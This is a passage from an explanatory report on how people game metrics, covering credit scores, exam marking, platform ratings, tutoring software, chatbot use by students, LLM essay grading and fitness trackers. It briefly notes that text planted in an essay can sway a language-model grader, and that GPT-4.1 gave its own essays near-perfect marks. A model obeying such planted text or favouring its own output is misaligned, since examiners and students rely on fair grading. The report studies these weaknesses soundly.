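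Amazon has since tried to keep measuring AI use without setting targets for it. In October 2026 it published a memo to its software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed", but adds that they correlate well with the results that matter and that managers may use them with care. It advises managers to find out why the lightest users aren't benefiting from AI and to check whether the heaviest users are getting more done.

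The second check is a sensible way to catch tokenmaxxing if managers can measure what their engineers deliver. The claim about correlation is hard to assess because the memo gives no figures. Even if it is accurate, good engineers may have taken up AI sooner, in which case pushing everyone else to use more tokens would not make them as productive. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that the memo leaves open whether the measures affect reviews and promotions. This is unlikely to reassure employees who already feared that they did.

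All of this is a case report based on journalists' conversations with a few employees. Nobody has published how many people padded their figures or how much the padding cost. The Chinese company's records are much better evidence of scale. The Amazon case also shows that people will game a score with no formal consequences if they think their boss can see it.

### What lenders did with credit scores

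A borrower may game a credit score by trying to raise it, and a lender may do so by exploiting someone else's reliance on it. The American mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis shows how lenders' actions can make a score lose its value even without borrowers manipulating it.

Many lenders sold the mortgages they made, and banks bundled them into investments, a process called securitization. Investors could see a borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a careful loan officer might learn in conversation, such as whether the borrower's job was secure.

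A credit score of 620 had become a common dividing line. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, released research linking about half of all defaults to borrowers who scored below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. The number of mortgages jumps at that score. The jump can arise because lenders approve more people above the line, so it can look like bunching even if no borrower has moved across it.

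Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, on either side of a credit score of 620. Someone who scores 621 should be slightly safer than someone who scores 619. Yet among loans that lenders had sold, those just above 620 defaulted around 10% to 25% more often than those just below. Keys and colleagues argue that this happened because loans above 620 were easier to sell. A lender who expected to sell a loan had little reason to spend time checking the borrower, so weaker applicants got through. This is a form of gaming in which lenders neglect whatever the buyer can't see.

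Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explain the same jump differently. Extra checks cost money and are most worthwhile for risky applicants. A lender that follows Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines might therefore check carefully below 620 and lightly above it, even if it plans to keep every loan. Defaults would still jump at 620, but the jump would not show that selling loans made lenders careless. Keys and colleagues replied that this critique wrongly mixed loans sold to private investors with those sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Bubb and Kaufman (2011) responded.

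Both sides think lenders checked applicants less carefully above 620, but they disagree about the motive, and the jump in defaults can't settle that by itself. Whether this was gaming depends on the motive. A lender who skips checks and passes the losses to an investor is exploiting the score, while one who saves money on checks and bears the losses is making a business decision.

#### How default models stopped working

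*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) gives evidence that doesn't depend on the cut-off. It covers securitized subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling more and more of their loans. Over time, the interest rates that lenders charged came to depend only on the facts they reported to investors, and not on other information that could help predict default.

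Suppose two applicants both score 640 and want the same loan, but one has a secure job and the other expects to lose theirs. In 1998, a lender who meant to keep the loan would find this out and turn the second applicant away. The records would then show that people who score 640 usually repay, but not that a loan officer had already rejected the riskiest of them. By 2005, the lender no longer asks, and both applicants get a loan. A model trained on the 1998 records will now predict too few defaults, even though the scores and the formula haven't changed.

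Rajan and colleagues found that a model built on loans from years when lenders sold fewer of their loans underestimated later defaults. Falling house prices also drove up defaults, so the underestimate alone is only weak evidence for their explanation. But the model's errors were largest for the borrowers about whom a loan officer's private knowledge would have been most useful, as their explanation predicts.

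This is close to what Goodhart described. A relationship that held while lenders used the score alongside their own judgement broke down once they relied on the score alone. Strategy-robust rules like those tested in Kenya would not have helped much, because the lenders, not the borrowers, had changed their behaviour.

### What borrowers did with borrowed accounts

Some borrowers have raised their credit scores by paying to be added to a stranger's credit-card account. An American cardholder can add an "authorised user", who may use the card but isn't responsible for the debt. The account's history can then appear on that person's credit record. The rule was useful for married couples and for parents with grown-up children, but by the mid-2000s companies were selling places on strangers' accounts. A customer with a poor or short record paid a fee, and the company found someone with an old,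 well-managed card who would add the customer in return for a share of the money. The customer typically never received a card.

Adding someone else's payment record to a customer's credit file is a clear case of gaming, because the score may rise while the customer's income, debts and habits stay the same. Brevoort, Avery and Canner (2013), in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, estimate that this can raise scores materially, particularly for people with little credit history of their own. One long record of another person's on-time payments can outweigh everything else in their file.

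It was hard to stop people from buying authorised-user accounts without hurting those who used them as intended. Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next credit-scoring formula would ignore authorised-user accounts. After objections, partly on behalf of spouses who had built up their credit through these accounts, it reversed the decision in 2008 and said the new formula would instead try to discount accounts that people had bought.

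Lenders' shortcuts and borrowed accounts call for different remedies. A better scoring formula might detect a stranger's credit card on an applicant's credit record, but it can't make a lender ask about the applicant's job if the lender will have sold the loan by the time the applicant loses that job.

### Exams that teachers marked themselves

High-school students in New York State must pass exams called the Regents to graduate. The usual pass mark was 65, and for many years teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found far too many New York City scores at or just above the pass marks and far too few just below.

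Students could not have produced this by themselves, because nobody can study precisely enough to get 65 instead of 64, and a student in the exam room doesn't know the running total. The teacher who adds up the marks knows the total and can usually find another point in an essay or a half-finished calculation. State rules even required teachers to re-mark maths and science papers that had just missed the pass mark. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs.

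Teachers seem to have manipulated scores out of a shared custom of not failing a student by a point or two. Dee and colleagues found little evidence that they did it to protect themselves. Officials judged schools by their results, but the manipulation did not seem to depend on pressure from school ratings or on bonuses for teachers.

Having a score inflated past the pass mark raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that the inflation helped weaker students who might otherwise have dropped out, but harmed stronger students, who would otherwise have retaken the exam and learned the material properly. A teacher who added a point may not have known whether it would help or harm that student.

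After press coverage of the odd distribution, the state stopped the second marking of near misses in 2011, and the city then stopped having teachers mark their own school's papers. The bunching shrank and then disappeared, which is strong evidence that the markers had caused it, because the pass marks and students' reasons for wanting to reach them had stayed the same.

### Ratings that rise without better service

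Average customer ratings on many online platforms tend to rise gradually. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. The average rating rose from under four stars in 2007 to nearly five in 2016.

To test whether the freelancers had improved, Filippas and colleagues used a second rating that employers gave in private, which the freelancer and future employers couldn't see. Private ratings did not rise along with the public ones, and some employers who privately reported a bad experience still gave a good public rating. When the platform later began to publish averages of the private ratings, those started to rise too. The freelancers' work is unlikely to have suddenly improved just then, so the change in who could see the ratings is a better explanation.

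Employers had little to gain from a higher average. They seem to have been reluctant to harm someone's livelihood, and a less than perfect rating did more harm as ratings rose. A four-star rating is unremarkable when the average is four stars, but it can lose a freelancer work when nearly everyone has five. A considerate employer therefore gives five stars for a mediocre job, which raises the average again. Freelancers can add to the pressure by asking for five stars, as some ride-hailing drivers do, but ratings could inflate even if nobody asked.

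Like the Regents results, these scores were inflated because the raters cared about the people they rated. An AI assessor has no such sympathy by default, although it may have other biases that people can exploit. Inflation crowds the top of the scale, so ratings no longer distinguish an excellent freelancer from an adequate one, although a very low rating may still be a useful warning.

### When feedback improved driving

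Inflated ratings can still influence how people work. In *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2024) tested this at Uber with a measure that didn't depend on passengers' opinions. Sensors in drivers' phones recorded how they drove, including how sharply they braked and accelerated. If drivers had responded to low ratings only with charm or bottled water, their ratings might have recovered without any change in their driving.

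Uber drivers drove better after the company warned them that their ratings were low. Some improvement would be likely even without a warning, because drivers tend to get one after an unusually bad spell. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Uber told some drivers, chosen at random, how they had been driving. The information led to better driving, and the worst drivers improved most. Because the choice was random, a run of bad luck can't explain the difference.

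This counts as improvement rather than gaming, at least for passengers who want a smooth ride. The feedback concerned things drivers control directly, and the easiest way to record fewer sharp stops is to make fewer of them. A query count is different, because repeating a question is easier than finding a new use for an AI assistant. The result may not hold if much more depends on the sensor data. A driver who could lose their job over one more hard stop might brake too late when a pedestrian steps into the road, or find a way to keep the phone from recording the stop.

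## Evidence from tutoring software and automated grading

Tutoring software has to estimate what students know from answers they may have guessed or copied. A student can easily enter the right answer to a maths problem without understanding it, whereas a driver would struggle to record fewer sharp stops without braking more gently.

### How tutoring software estimates what a student knows

Many tutoring programs set problems on a skill until a statistical model estimates that the student has probably mastered it. The designers choose how high that probability must be. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, explain a standard model called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which updates its estimate of the chance that the student knows the skill after each answer. The model allows for mistakes by students who know the skill and correct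 guesses by students who don't.

Suppose a program starts by assuming that 30% of students can already add fractions. Students who can do it answer correctly 90% of the time, and the rest guess correctly 20% of the time. Out of 100 students, 27 of the 30 who know the skill will get the first problem right, along with 14 of the 70 who don't. A student who gets it right therefore has a 27 in 41 chance of knowing the skill, or 66%. If P is the estimate before the answer, s the chance of a slip and g the chance of a lucky guess, the estimate after a correct answer is

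P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

The program also assumes that students sometimes learn from working on a problem. If 10% of those who didn't know the skill learn it from this problem, the estimate rises to 69%. A second correct answer raises it to 92% and a third to 98%. A program that requires 95% would then move the student on. A wrong answer to the first problem would have cut the estimate to 15%.

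*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes two common ways students get past a problem without thinking about it. They click for hints until the program gives them the answer, or they enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepts one. Neither should register as learning in a program that counts only the first attempt. But the program eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, which a student may be able to answer from memory. Teachers also told the researchers that they moved slow students on to keep them level with the class. A student who kept doing this could therefore finish a lesson without learning the material.

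### Watching students game the software

Researchers reported this behaviour as early as 1973, among students using computer lessons on teletype machines. One high-school student called it "sleazing". In Ryan Baker's retrospective *Gaming the System*, the lead researcher recalls holding a contest to find a better name, which "gaming the system" won.

In the 2004 study, Baker and colleagues observed 70 American students aged about 12 to 14 while they used a program that taught them to draw scatterplots. Two observers watched the students in a fixed order, each for 20 seconds at a time, out of the corner of an eye so the student wouldn't notice. They made 563 observations, about eight per student. They recorded gaming when a student made several rapid, systematic wrong attempts or help requests within the 20 seconds.

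Students gamed the software in 3% of the observations, but the observers saw 24% of students do it at least once. Students who gamed more did worse on a later test, with a correlation of −0.38. Chatting about other things took up more time, 11%, but its correlation with test scores was −0.19, which could be chance. Lost time is therefore unlikely to explain why gamers did worse.

Students who gamed also knew less to begin with. The next table compares average test scores before and after the lesson.

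| Students | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All students never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

Comparing students who started at the same level reduces the gap from 34 points to 24. With only eight frequent gamers, chance would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time. The measure of gaming was also rough. With eight observations per student, a single sighting of gaming would put a student's rate at about 12%, which could make an occasional gamer look like a frequent one.

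Even a larger study of this kind could not show that gaming caused the poor results. Baker and colleagues suggest that some students may care more about finishing problems than about learning, and would therefore learn less even when they weren't gaming. Others may have given up on the steps they found hardest and gamed only those. Boredom seems a less likely cause, because frequent gamers spent about as much time on other distractions as everyone else.

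#### Finding gaming in the logs

Observers can't sit in every classroom, so researchers built programs that detect gaming from logs of students' clicks. People first judge when students are gaming, either by watching them in class or by reading the logs, and researchers then train a model to find the same patterns. Very fast answers are one sign. Liu and colleagues cite research that links answers in under five seconds with guessing, although a student who knows the material well may be just as quick.

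Estimates of how many students game the system vary with the software and with what researchers count. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students do this at least sometimes across the systems studied. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, cite a 2024 estimate of 94%. Continuous logs can record a single instance that an observer would miss, so a high percentage may include many students who rarely game the system.

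How much students game tutoring software seems to depend more on the software's design than on their own traits. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which design features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics.

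Zhang and colleagues also asked ten students to think aloud while they used a chemistry tutor. The researchers divided the logs into clips of eight actions and found gaming in a third of them. Students spoke more during those clips, averaging 105 words compared with 74 in the others. They were also more likely to read out hints or notice errors, and less likely to plan. Gaming therefore took some mental effort, at least for these students, but they used it to find the answer rather than a method. Ten paid volunteers talking to a researcher may not behave like a class of teenagers, though. Ryan Baker recalls a colleague whose students stopped gaming in the laboratory when she asked them to, while students in classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

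#### When gaming spoils the estimates

Tutoring programs learn from all their students' records, so one student's gaming can make the estimates for others less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding simulated gaming to real records from two maths programs and retraining three types of model. Random guessing reduced a standard measure of the models' accuracy by 15% on average. Abusing hints reduced it by about 2%, and trying each answer in turn made almost no difference.

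The 15% is probably a poor guide to real classrooms. Up to half of the training data was corrupt, and Liu and colleagues simulated guessing by changing correct answers to wrong ones. Real guessers are often students who would have got the answer wrong anyway, so their guesses should do less damage. The other two tricks had a small effect, but they could still be a problem, because a model can predict the next answer well and still give a student credit for a skill they don't have.

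### Software that responds to gaming

Designers first tried to make gaming harder. They split hints into several stages, delayed each stage or removed the final hint, which gave the answer. In 2004, Baker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown conclusively that these changes worked. They expected students to find new tricks and worried that the changes would hinder the majority, who used hints properly. They wanted software to detect gaming as it happened and respond only to the students who did it.

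Zhang and colleagues report that messages discouraging students from gaming have reduced it, while adding game-like rewards has had limited success. But students who game less don't necessarily learn more. If they game because they want to finish as quickly as possible, a student who can no longer click through the hints may just copy from a neighbour.

Another approach is to offer help before the student asks for it. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) compared two versions of a program, one of which offered hints when it predicted that students needed them. Students using that version made fewer rapid requests for hints. They could still have tried to trigger hints by making useless steps, but they made no more of these than the other group. The unrequested hints were also only partly worked steps, so students still had to do some of the work themselves. The drop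 in rapid requests may overstate the benefit, because students who have just received a hint have less reason to ask for another.

### Getting answers from AI tutors

Students can get a whole problem solved by pasting it into a chatbot, which takes less patience than clicking through hints. This undermines the calculation that tutoring software uses to estimate what students know. In the fractions example, the program assumed that a student who didn't know the skill had a 20% chance of getting the answer right. With a chatbot, that chance might be 90%, the same as for a student who knows the skill. Correct answers would then be no evidence that the student knows the skill, but the program would still raise its estimate to 98% after three of them.

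In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised maths in three groups. One group used a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Another used a GPT-4 tutor that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, teachers had helped to design and that gave hints instead of answers. The third had only their usual materials. All the students then took a test without AI.

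| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Test grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | about the same |

The practice grades stopped being a useful guide to what students had learned. Students with the plain chatbot got higher practice grades than those without AI but had learned less. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have expected a huge improvement that did not appear in the test.

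PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer, although its answers were right only 51% of the time. Copying wrong answers may have caused some of the harm to their learning. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but a student who copies a correct answer still misses the practice of solving the problem.

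#### A change in study habits

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside an experiment, using ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths program with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to work with a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

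To see whether students had also learned less, the researchers used the ALEKS test, which over 400 American colleges use to place students in their first maths course. A low score can mean extra courses, fees and time. When someone supervised the test, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, that drop would leave 53%. When nobody supervised it, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% to 74%.

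Apart from AI use, it is hard to see why students would do worse than before under supervision and better without it. Students also answered word problems faster than before only when unsupervised, so they had not simply become quicker at maths. But Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. The estimated fall in supervised results is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, but the results are unflattering to the product because they suggest that it now credits some students with knowledge they lack.

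#### How often students ask for the answer

Students may understate how much they rely on AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

Kobler and colleagues examined 500 conversations between university students and AI systems. They used a language model to classify what students wanted, and checked its judgements against their own on about half the conversations. Students mainly sought answers in 92% of conversations with an unrestricted assistant and in 66.5% of conversations with tutors designed to guide them. When an AI offered guidance, students resisted it about equally often in both settings.

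Seeking an answer isn't always gaming. One of the guided tutors gave students past exam questions to practise on, and its conversations scored lowest for exploration even though students were using it as intended. All the unrestricted conversations came from one computer science course, where students may have had different needs.

Two other papers seem to use data from the same course, which had 203 students. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that over 95% of the AI's 14,637 replies either explained the material or solved the problem outright. How much help students got added little to predictions of their exam results, but nearly all the replies gave this kind of help, so there was little variation to study. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) reports that students continued productively after 63% of direct answers, compared with 82%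 of replies that checked the student's own work. Students who ask for a check have already tried the problem, so the type of reply may not explain the difference.

#### When AI helps students learn

Some recent experiments have found that students learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students who had used AI did better on a test taken immediately afterwards without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

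The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar divide in trials with 1,222 participants. AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Researchers randomised access to AI but not how people used it, so those who asked for solutions may have been less interested in learning to begin with, like the students who gamed the scatterplot lesson.

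Studies of the tool's design give stronger evidence, because researchers can assign the design at random. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial of an AI model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Pupils who had its support solved 66% of new problems on later topics, compared with 61% for pupils who had only human tutors. The trial was small, and Google was testing its own model. A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), involved 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. It found better results in supervised, in-person exams, where students could not have used AI to raise their scores.

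### Automated essay grading

Automated essay grading is harder than maths tutoring because essays have no single right answer. Researchers have worked on automated grading since the 1960s. Early systems relied mainly on surface features, such as length and vocabulary, and were poor at judging arguments.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) compared a modern version of this kind of grader with language models. To build the grader, they measured 108 features of Estonian students' essays and trained a statistical model to predict examiners' marks from them. Varied vocabulary, longer words and rarer words helped predict the vocabulary mark, and the number and length of paragraphs helped predict the structure mark.

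These features work because good writers tend to produce them, but a student who knew the formula could add long words without writing any better. Karjus and colleagues note that needless synonyms and technical terms can distort measures of vocabulary. The students in their study had no reason to add such words, because human examiners marked the essays and the researchers ran the automated graders afterwards. The statistical grader could therefore become less accurate if students knew it would mark their essays.

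#### How closely language models agree with examiners

The essays came from national trial exams in 2024, 781 by year 9 students and 764 by year 12 students. Two examiners had marked each one. Karjus and colleagues gave five language models the official criteria and asked them to award up to three points for each of nine aspects of an essay, such as argument and punctuation, for a maximum of 27. They tried two of the models on the year 12 essays.

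| | Year 9 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark from examiners | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| Models' average distance from the examiners' mean mark | 2.7 to 4.2 | 3.4 to 5.0 |
| Essays marked within the examiners' range | 46% to 68% | 36% to 55% |

The range in the last row runs from the sum of the lower marks for each aspect to the sum of the higher marks, so it can be wider than the gap between the two examiners' totals. Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within the human range, but by their figures the best model did so for only about two-thirds of the younger students' essays.

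Some models also gave marks that were too high. GPT-4.1 gave year 12 essays an average of 4.7 points more than the examiners did, and asking it to be stricter reduced the excess only to 4.3. An exam board could correct for a constant excess by subtracting it from every mark, but not for errors that vary from essay to essay. The statistical grader did about as well as the language models or better on the language-related aspects it covered, especially punctuation. The language models tested are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better.

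Human marking is also imperfect. In Estonia's 2024 exams, 8.5% of year 12 essays needed a third examiner because the first two disagreed too much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher mark. New York teachers inflated marks on purpose when they scored their own schools' Regents exams.

#### Writing for the grader

Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays, with guidance based on the marking criteria. It then graded them in a separate step, giving 19 the full 27 marks and the other one 26. It gave real students an average of 18.2. No human examiner marked the AI's essays, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect the model's bias toward its own style. They may also reflect how precisely the essays followed the criteria. Students can read the criteria too, and one who learned to write to them might score well without having much to say.

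Text inside an essay can also sway a language model that grades it, as Karjus and colleagues confirmed in a small test. They recommend keeping human examiners, either as one of two markers or to check unusual cases. That would catch some manipulation but would not stop students from adapting honest work to what they think will suit an AI, as people did when they wrote captions for ChatGPT.

### Scoring engagement

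Dashboards can show teachers how engaged each student seems or who is at risk of failing. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have used detectors of gaming to predict grades and dropout, and to direct teachers' attention to students who need help. But a teacher may not know how to respond to a prediction, even an accurate one. Making a student click more slowly, for instance, would remove a warning sign without teaching them anything.

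Engagement is also a questionable measure of learning. Kobler and colleagues gave each AI conversation an engagement score from 0 to 1. Conversations with the unrestricted assistant scored slightly higher on average than those with the guided tutors (0.71 against 0.69), although the assistant's users were much more likely to seek answers. In a separate set of 100 conversations, students' satisfaction with the AI had no detectable relationship with whether they were exploring ideas or seeking answers. None of these measures tested what students had learned, but they suggest that an engaged conversation can consist largely of requests for answers.

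The researchers calculated these scores afterwards, so neither students nor teachers could react to them. If a teacher used the engagement score for grading, students could easily raise it by sending more messages, which count for 40%, and by adding remarks such as "I see", which count for another 15%. Baker and colleagues saw a similar risk in 2004, when they proposed an "effort meter" that would show teachers who was gaming the software and could count towards grades. They hoped it would make students try to learn, or at least try to behave in ways the software would count as learning.

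## Evidence from fitness trackers and apps

Fitness trackers infer how much people exercise from the way a device moves. This is easier than inferring what students know from their answers, as tutoring software does, because walking moves a phone in a fairly regular pattern. But people can imitate that pattern without walking, and even when they do exercise, it may not be the exercise they need.

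### How a phone turns motion into steps

A phone's accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and its gyroscope measures how fast the phone rotates around each of them. Each step jolts the phone, so a simple step counter can count jolts that come at a walking rhythm. More complex software, called an activity classifier, labels what the person is doing.

*Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior* (Saeb, Körding and Mohr, 2015) describes a classifier that distinguishes walking from sitting. It takes 50 readings a second from each sensor and groups them into four-second stretches that start one second apart. For each stretch, it calculates 260 features, such as the average reading, the largest reading and the strength of different rhythms. It then runs the features through 200 decision trees and labels the stretch with the activity that most of the trees predict.

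Fitness trackers count steps reasonably accurately for people who use them honestly. *Put your money where your feet are* (De Buisonjé, Brosig and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which most commercial trackers were off by less than 10% in everyday use, usually because they counted slightly too many steps.

The link between steps and health is looser. De Buisonjé and colleagues also cite a study that linked an extra 1,700 steps a day with 41% lower mortality among older women. Some of that difference may arise because illness makes people walk less, in which case a high step count is partly a sign of good health rather than a cause of it. An insurer also cannot apply the link to steps that a customer recorded by shaking a phone.

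### Paying people to fool a classifier

Saeb and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn to recognise such tricks. They recruited 14 people aged 23 to 38 and gave each a phone running the software. Participants first sat normally for five minutes and walked normally for five minutes, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each person on these recordings.

Participants then tried to fool the classifier into detecting walking while they sat on a chair, and sitting while they walked. The phone beeped whenever it detected the true activity, so they could tell at once whether a trick was working. An attempt succeeded if the classifier was wrong more than half the time, and each success earned $2. After a success, the researchers retrained the classifier on the recording of the trick and asked the person to try again. The experiment ended when an attempt failed, or after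 ten rounds.

Most people who were pretending to walk shook the phone by hand. Some moved it back and forth, some drew circles with it, and others put it in a pocket and moved their legs or torso. To hide real walking, they walked very smoothly, changed their pace or cushioned the phone with a hand.

Four of the 14 never fooled the classifier. Most of the others fooled it more than 95% of the time at first but did worse after each retraining, and nobody succeeded for more than three rounds. The paper's abstract mentions five rounds of retraining, which doesn't match its detailed results.

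The researchers also tested whether training a classifier on one person's tricks helps it catch another's. They trained new classifiers on recordings from one to 13 participants and tested them on people left out of the training. The next table shows how often the classifiers identified the true activity when someone tried to disguise it.

| Training recordings | From one person | From 13 people |
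|---|---|---|
| Normal activity only | 38% | 47% |
| Normal and deceptive activity | 59% | 84% |

Classifiers trained only on normal activity did worse than guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time, because people were trying to fool them. The abstract reports an improvement from 38% to 84%, but the second classifier had learned from more people as well as from their tricks. For classifiers trained on 13 people, adding the tricks raised accuracy from 47% to 84%. It made little difference to accuracy on normal activity, so honest users would not have seen many more errors.

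An insurer would care most about people who sit and pretend to walk, but the best classifier did worse on these cases than its average suggests. It recognised 89% of disguised walking but only 75% of disguised sitting, so someone shaking a phone on the sofa would still have got credit for walking about a quarter of the time.

The test may also have been too easy. Saeb and colleagues trained the 13-person classifiers after the experiment, so nobody had a chance to look for weaknesses in those classifiers. People had tried the tricks in the test on earlier versions. An insurance customer would have months to experiment and more than $2 to gain. Saeb and colleagues mention a life insurer that offered 15% off to customers who were active for at least 15 minutes a day.

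The study also covered only fourteen people and two activities, while a commercial tracker may have to tell running from cycling and a bus ride from both. Participants had to keep the phone with them, so they couldn't attach it to a pet, put it in a clothes dryer or lend it to a more active friend. To detect lending, the software would have to recognise who was walking, because the friend's walk is real.

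### Betting on step counts

StepBet, an American app, lets people bet that they will walk more. In a typical challenge, a player stakes $40 for six weeks. The app bases the player's goals on their average step count over up to 90 past days. Each week the player must walk 10% more than that average on four days and 30% more on another two, and can rest on the seventh. Anyone who misses a weekly goal loses the stake, and the winners divide the losers' money after the company takes its cut.

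De Buisonjé and colleagues analysed the first challenges of 72,974 players between 2015 and 2020. The players averaged 7,774 steps a day beforehand and 10,197 during the challenge, a 31% increase. The 73% who won took 3,465 more steps a day than before, while those who lost took 398 fewer.

Winners averaged 44% more steps than before, well beyond what the rules required. Someone who did the minimum on six days and walked a normal amount on the rest day would average only 14% more, and someone who took no steps on the rest day could win without any overall increase. If people had mainly been looking for the easiest way to keep their stakes, the increase should have been much smaller.

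But the recorded increase may exaggerate the extra walking. Someone who used to leave their phone on the desk could raise their count just by carrying it everywhere. Their goals would also be easier to reach, because the app would have based them on too low an average. A person could deliberately lower that average by leaving the tracker at home for a few weeks before joining, though few people are likely to plan that far ahead for $40. An AI fitness coach that sets personal goals from tracker records would have the same weakness.

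The study had no control group, and people who pay to join a walking challenge have probably already decided to walk more. The app also excluded unusually high and low days from the earlier average but not from the challenge figures. When de Buisonjé and colleagues put those days back, the winners' gain was smaller, although the overall pattern held. One researcher worked for WayBetter, the company behind StepBet, and held stock options in it. The company had agreed in advance to let the team publish whatever it found.

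Randomised trials suggest a smaller effect. A meta-analysis that de Buisonjé and colleagues cite found that financial incentives added an average of 607 steps a day, about a quarter of the increase among StepBet players. Those trials did not require people to stake their own money, and fear of losing a deposit may motivate people more than the hope of a reward. StepBet's customers were also eager, which probably explains some of the difference. They got personal goals and encouragement from one another too, so we can't tell from the study how much the bet itself contributed.

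Players with more money at stake were slightly more likely to win but increased their steps by less. For each additional $10 at stake, the increase was about 167 steps a day smaller. De Buisonjé and colleagues suggest that a bigger bet may focus people on meeting the goal rather than being active. This fits the idea that people under pressure do what the target requires and then stop. However, players chose their own challenges, so those who made bigger bets may have differed in other ways.

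#### How rewards programmes look for cheats

If everyone stakes $40 and 73% win, each winner profits by at most about $15, so cheating isn't very lucrative. Most of the money comes from other players, who therefore have a reason to report anyone suspicious. StepBet monitors step counts, flags those that look wrong and may ask the player for more data from their phone or tracker.

No one knows how much cheating gets past these checks. De Buisonjé and colleagues removed 13 people who averaged more than 60,000 steps a day, but that would not catch a winner who added 2,000 steps by shaking a phone. The researchers had only each player's average for the whole challenge, so they could not look for daily counts bunched just above the goals or for bursts of steps late at night.

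GOODcoins, a Canadian rewards programme, paid much less. A member could earn 10 coins, worth about 10 US cents, for walking 30 minutes in a day, and spend them in an online shop. *Behavioral Economics, Wearable Devices, and Cooperative Games* (Van Mierlo, Hyatt and colleagues, 2016) lists the programme's four defences against fraud. Software flagged unrealistic movement, staff reviewed how many people completed each challenge, the company watched for unusual spending in the shop, and members could report each other. Van Mierlo and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could not rule out fraud.

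They also argue that members would struggle to manipulate their results because trackers sent data to the programme continually. This would stop people from typing in invented figures, but not from shaking a phone to record steps they hadn't walked.

Higher rewards did not reliably raise completion rates. Members completed 41% of the challenges worth up to 50 coins, 67% of those worth 201 to 300 and 47% of those worth more than 600. Harder challenges may have offered more coins, so the figures don't show how the size of the reward affected completion. The 1,298 people with connected trackers averaged 107 minutes of activity a day, but van Mierlo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the programme had made them active or attracted people who already were.

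### Strava's leaderboards

People also submit false results when no money is involved. Strava, an exercise-sharing app, ranks users by how fast they complete set stretches of road or trail, and gives the fastest a crown. A rider on an electric bike, or a driver who leaves the app running, can easily beat everyone on an ordinary bike.

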